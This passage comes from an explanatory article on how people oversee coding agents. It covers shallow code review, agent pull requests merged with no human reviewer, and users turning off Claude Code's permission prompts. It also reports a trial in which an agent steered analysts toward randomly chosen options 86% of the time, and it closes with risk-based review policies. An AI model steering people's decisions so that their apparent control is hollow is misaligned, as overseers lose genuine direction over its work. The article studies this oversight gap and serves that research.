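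Manual review can also be shallow. Kerner reports that 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. These answers are self-reported, and the survey's sponsor benefits if human review looks inadequate. They are hard to reconcile with the slower, more heavily commented reviews in the Harvard data, unless reviewers spend longer on changes but still understand them less well.

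Open-source projects seem to review less. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of 230 merged agent pull requests in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer on GitHub. Claude Code's pull requests had a median time to merge of 25 minutes, and two-thirds had no human reviewer. The sample is small, and the programmer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it, which wouldn't count as a GitHub review.

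While an agent is running, people pay much more attention to its plans than to its individual actions. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command. Most commands are harmless, so a low rate is partly reasonable. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point skipped these requests by bypassing permissions or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions off. An earlier Anthropic study found that experienced users approve more actions automatically and interrupt more often, which is consistent with people saving their attention for when something looks wrong.

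But rejecting plans doesn't prove that people are directing the work. In the randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude Code. At certain decisions with more than one reasonable answer, the agent favoured an option the researchers had picked at random. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If there were two options, analysts who ignored the agent would have chosen its option about half the time.

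The options were meant to be defensible, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the agent's influence weakens Anthropic's finding that users make about 70% of planning decisions in Claude Code sessions. A transcript shows who stated a decision, but the agent may have steered the user towards it several messages earlier.

### Deciding which changes people read

Monperrus and many defenders of human review agree that people should look at risky changes, but they differ mainly on how much of the rest agents can approve. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* bases the depth of review on how much damage a fault could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the relevant area should check changes to payments, access rules, database structure and interfaces that other teams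 depend on.

Even a small exemption could shorten the queue considerably. If the invoice firm's overloaded reviewer stopped reading a quarter of the incoming changes, they would spend 68% of their time on reviews instead of 91%, and the average time per review would fall from 11.1 hours to just over 3. The firm might have to exempt more than a quarter if the safest changes are also the quickest to read. But it could keep human review and still get delays back to what they were before agents arrived.

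Sorting the changes correctly is the difficult part. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. A one-line edit to a date range looks safer than a 400-line page of help text, but only the edit can leave a day off every customer's invoice. CodeRabbit lets most of its own low-risk changes go live without human review and records the faults each engineer introduces. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, people review all of that engineer's work until the record improves. Most firms couldn't copy this policy yet, because only 22% of respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach users.
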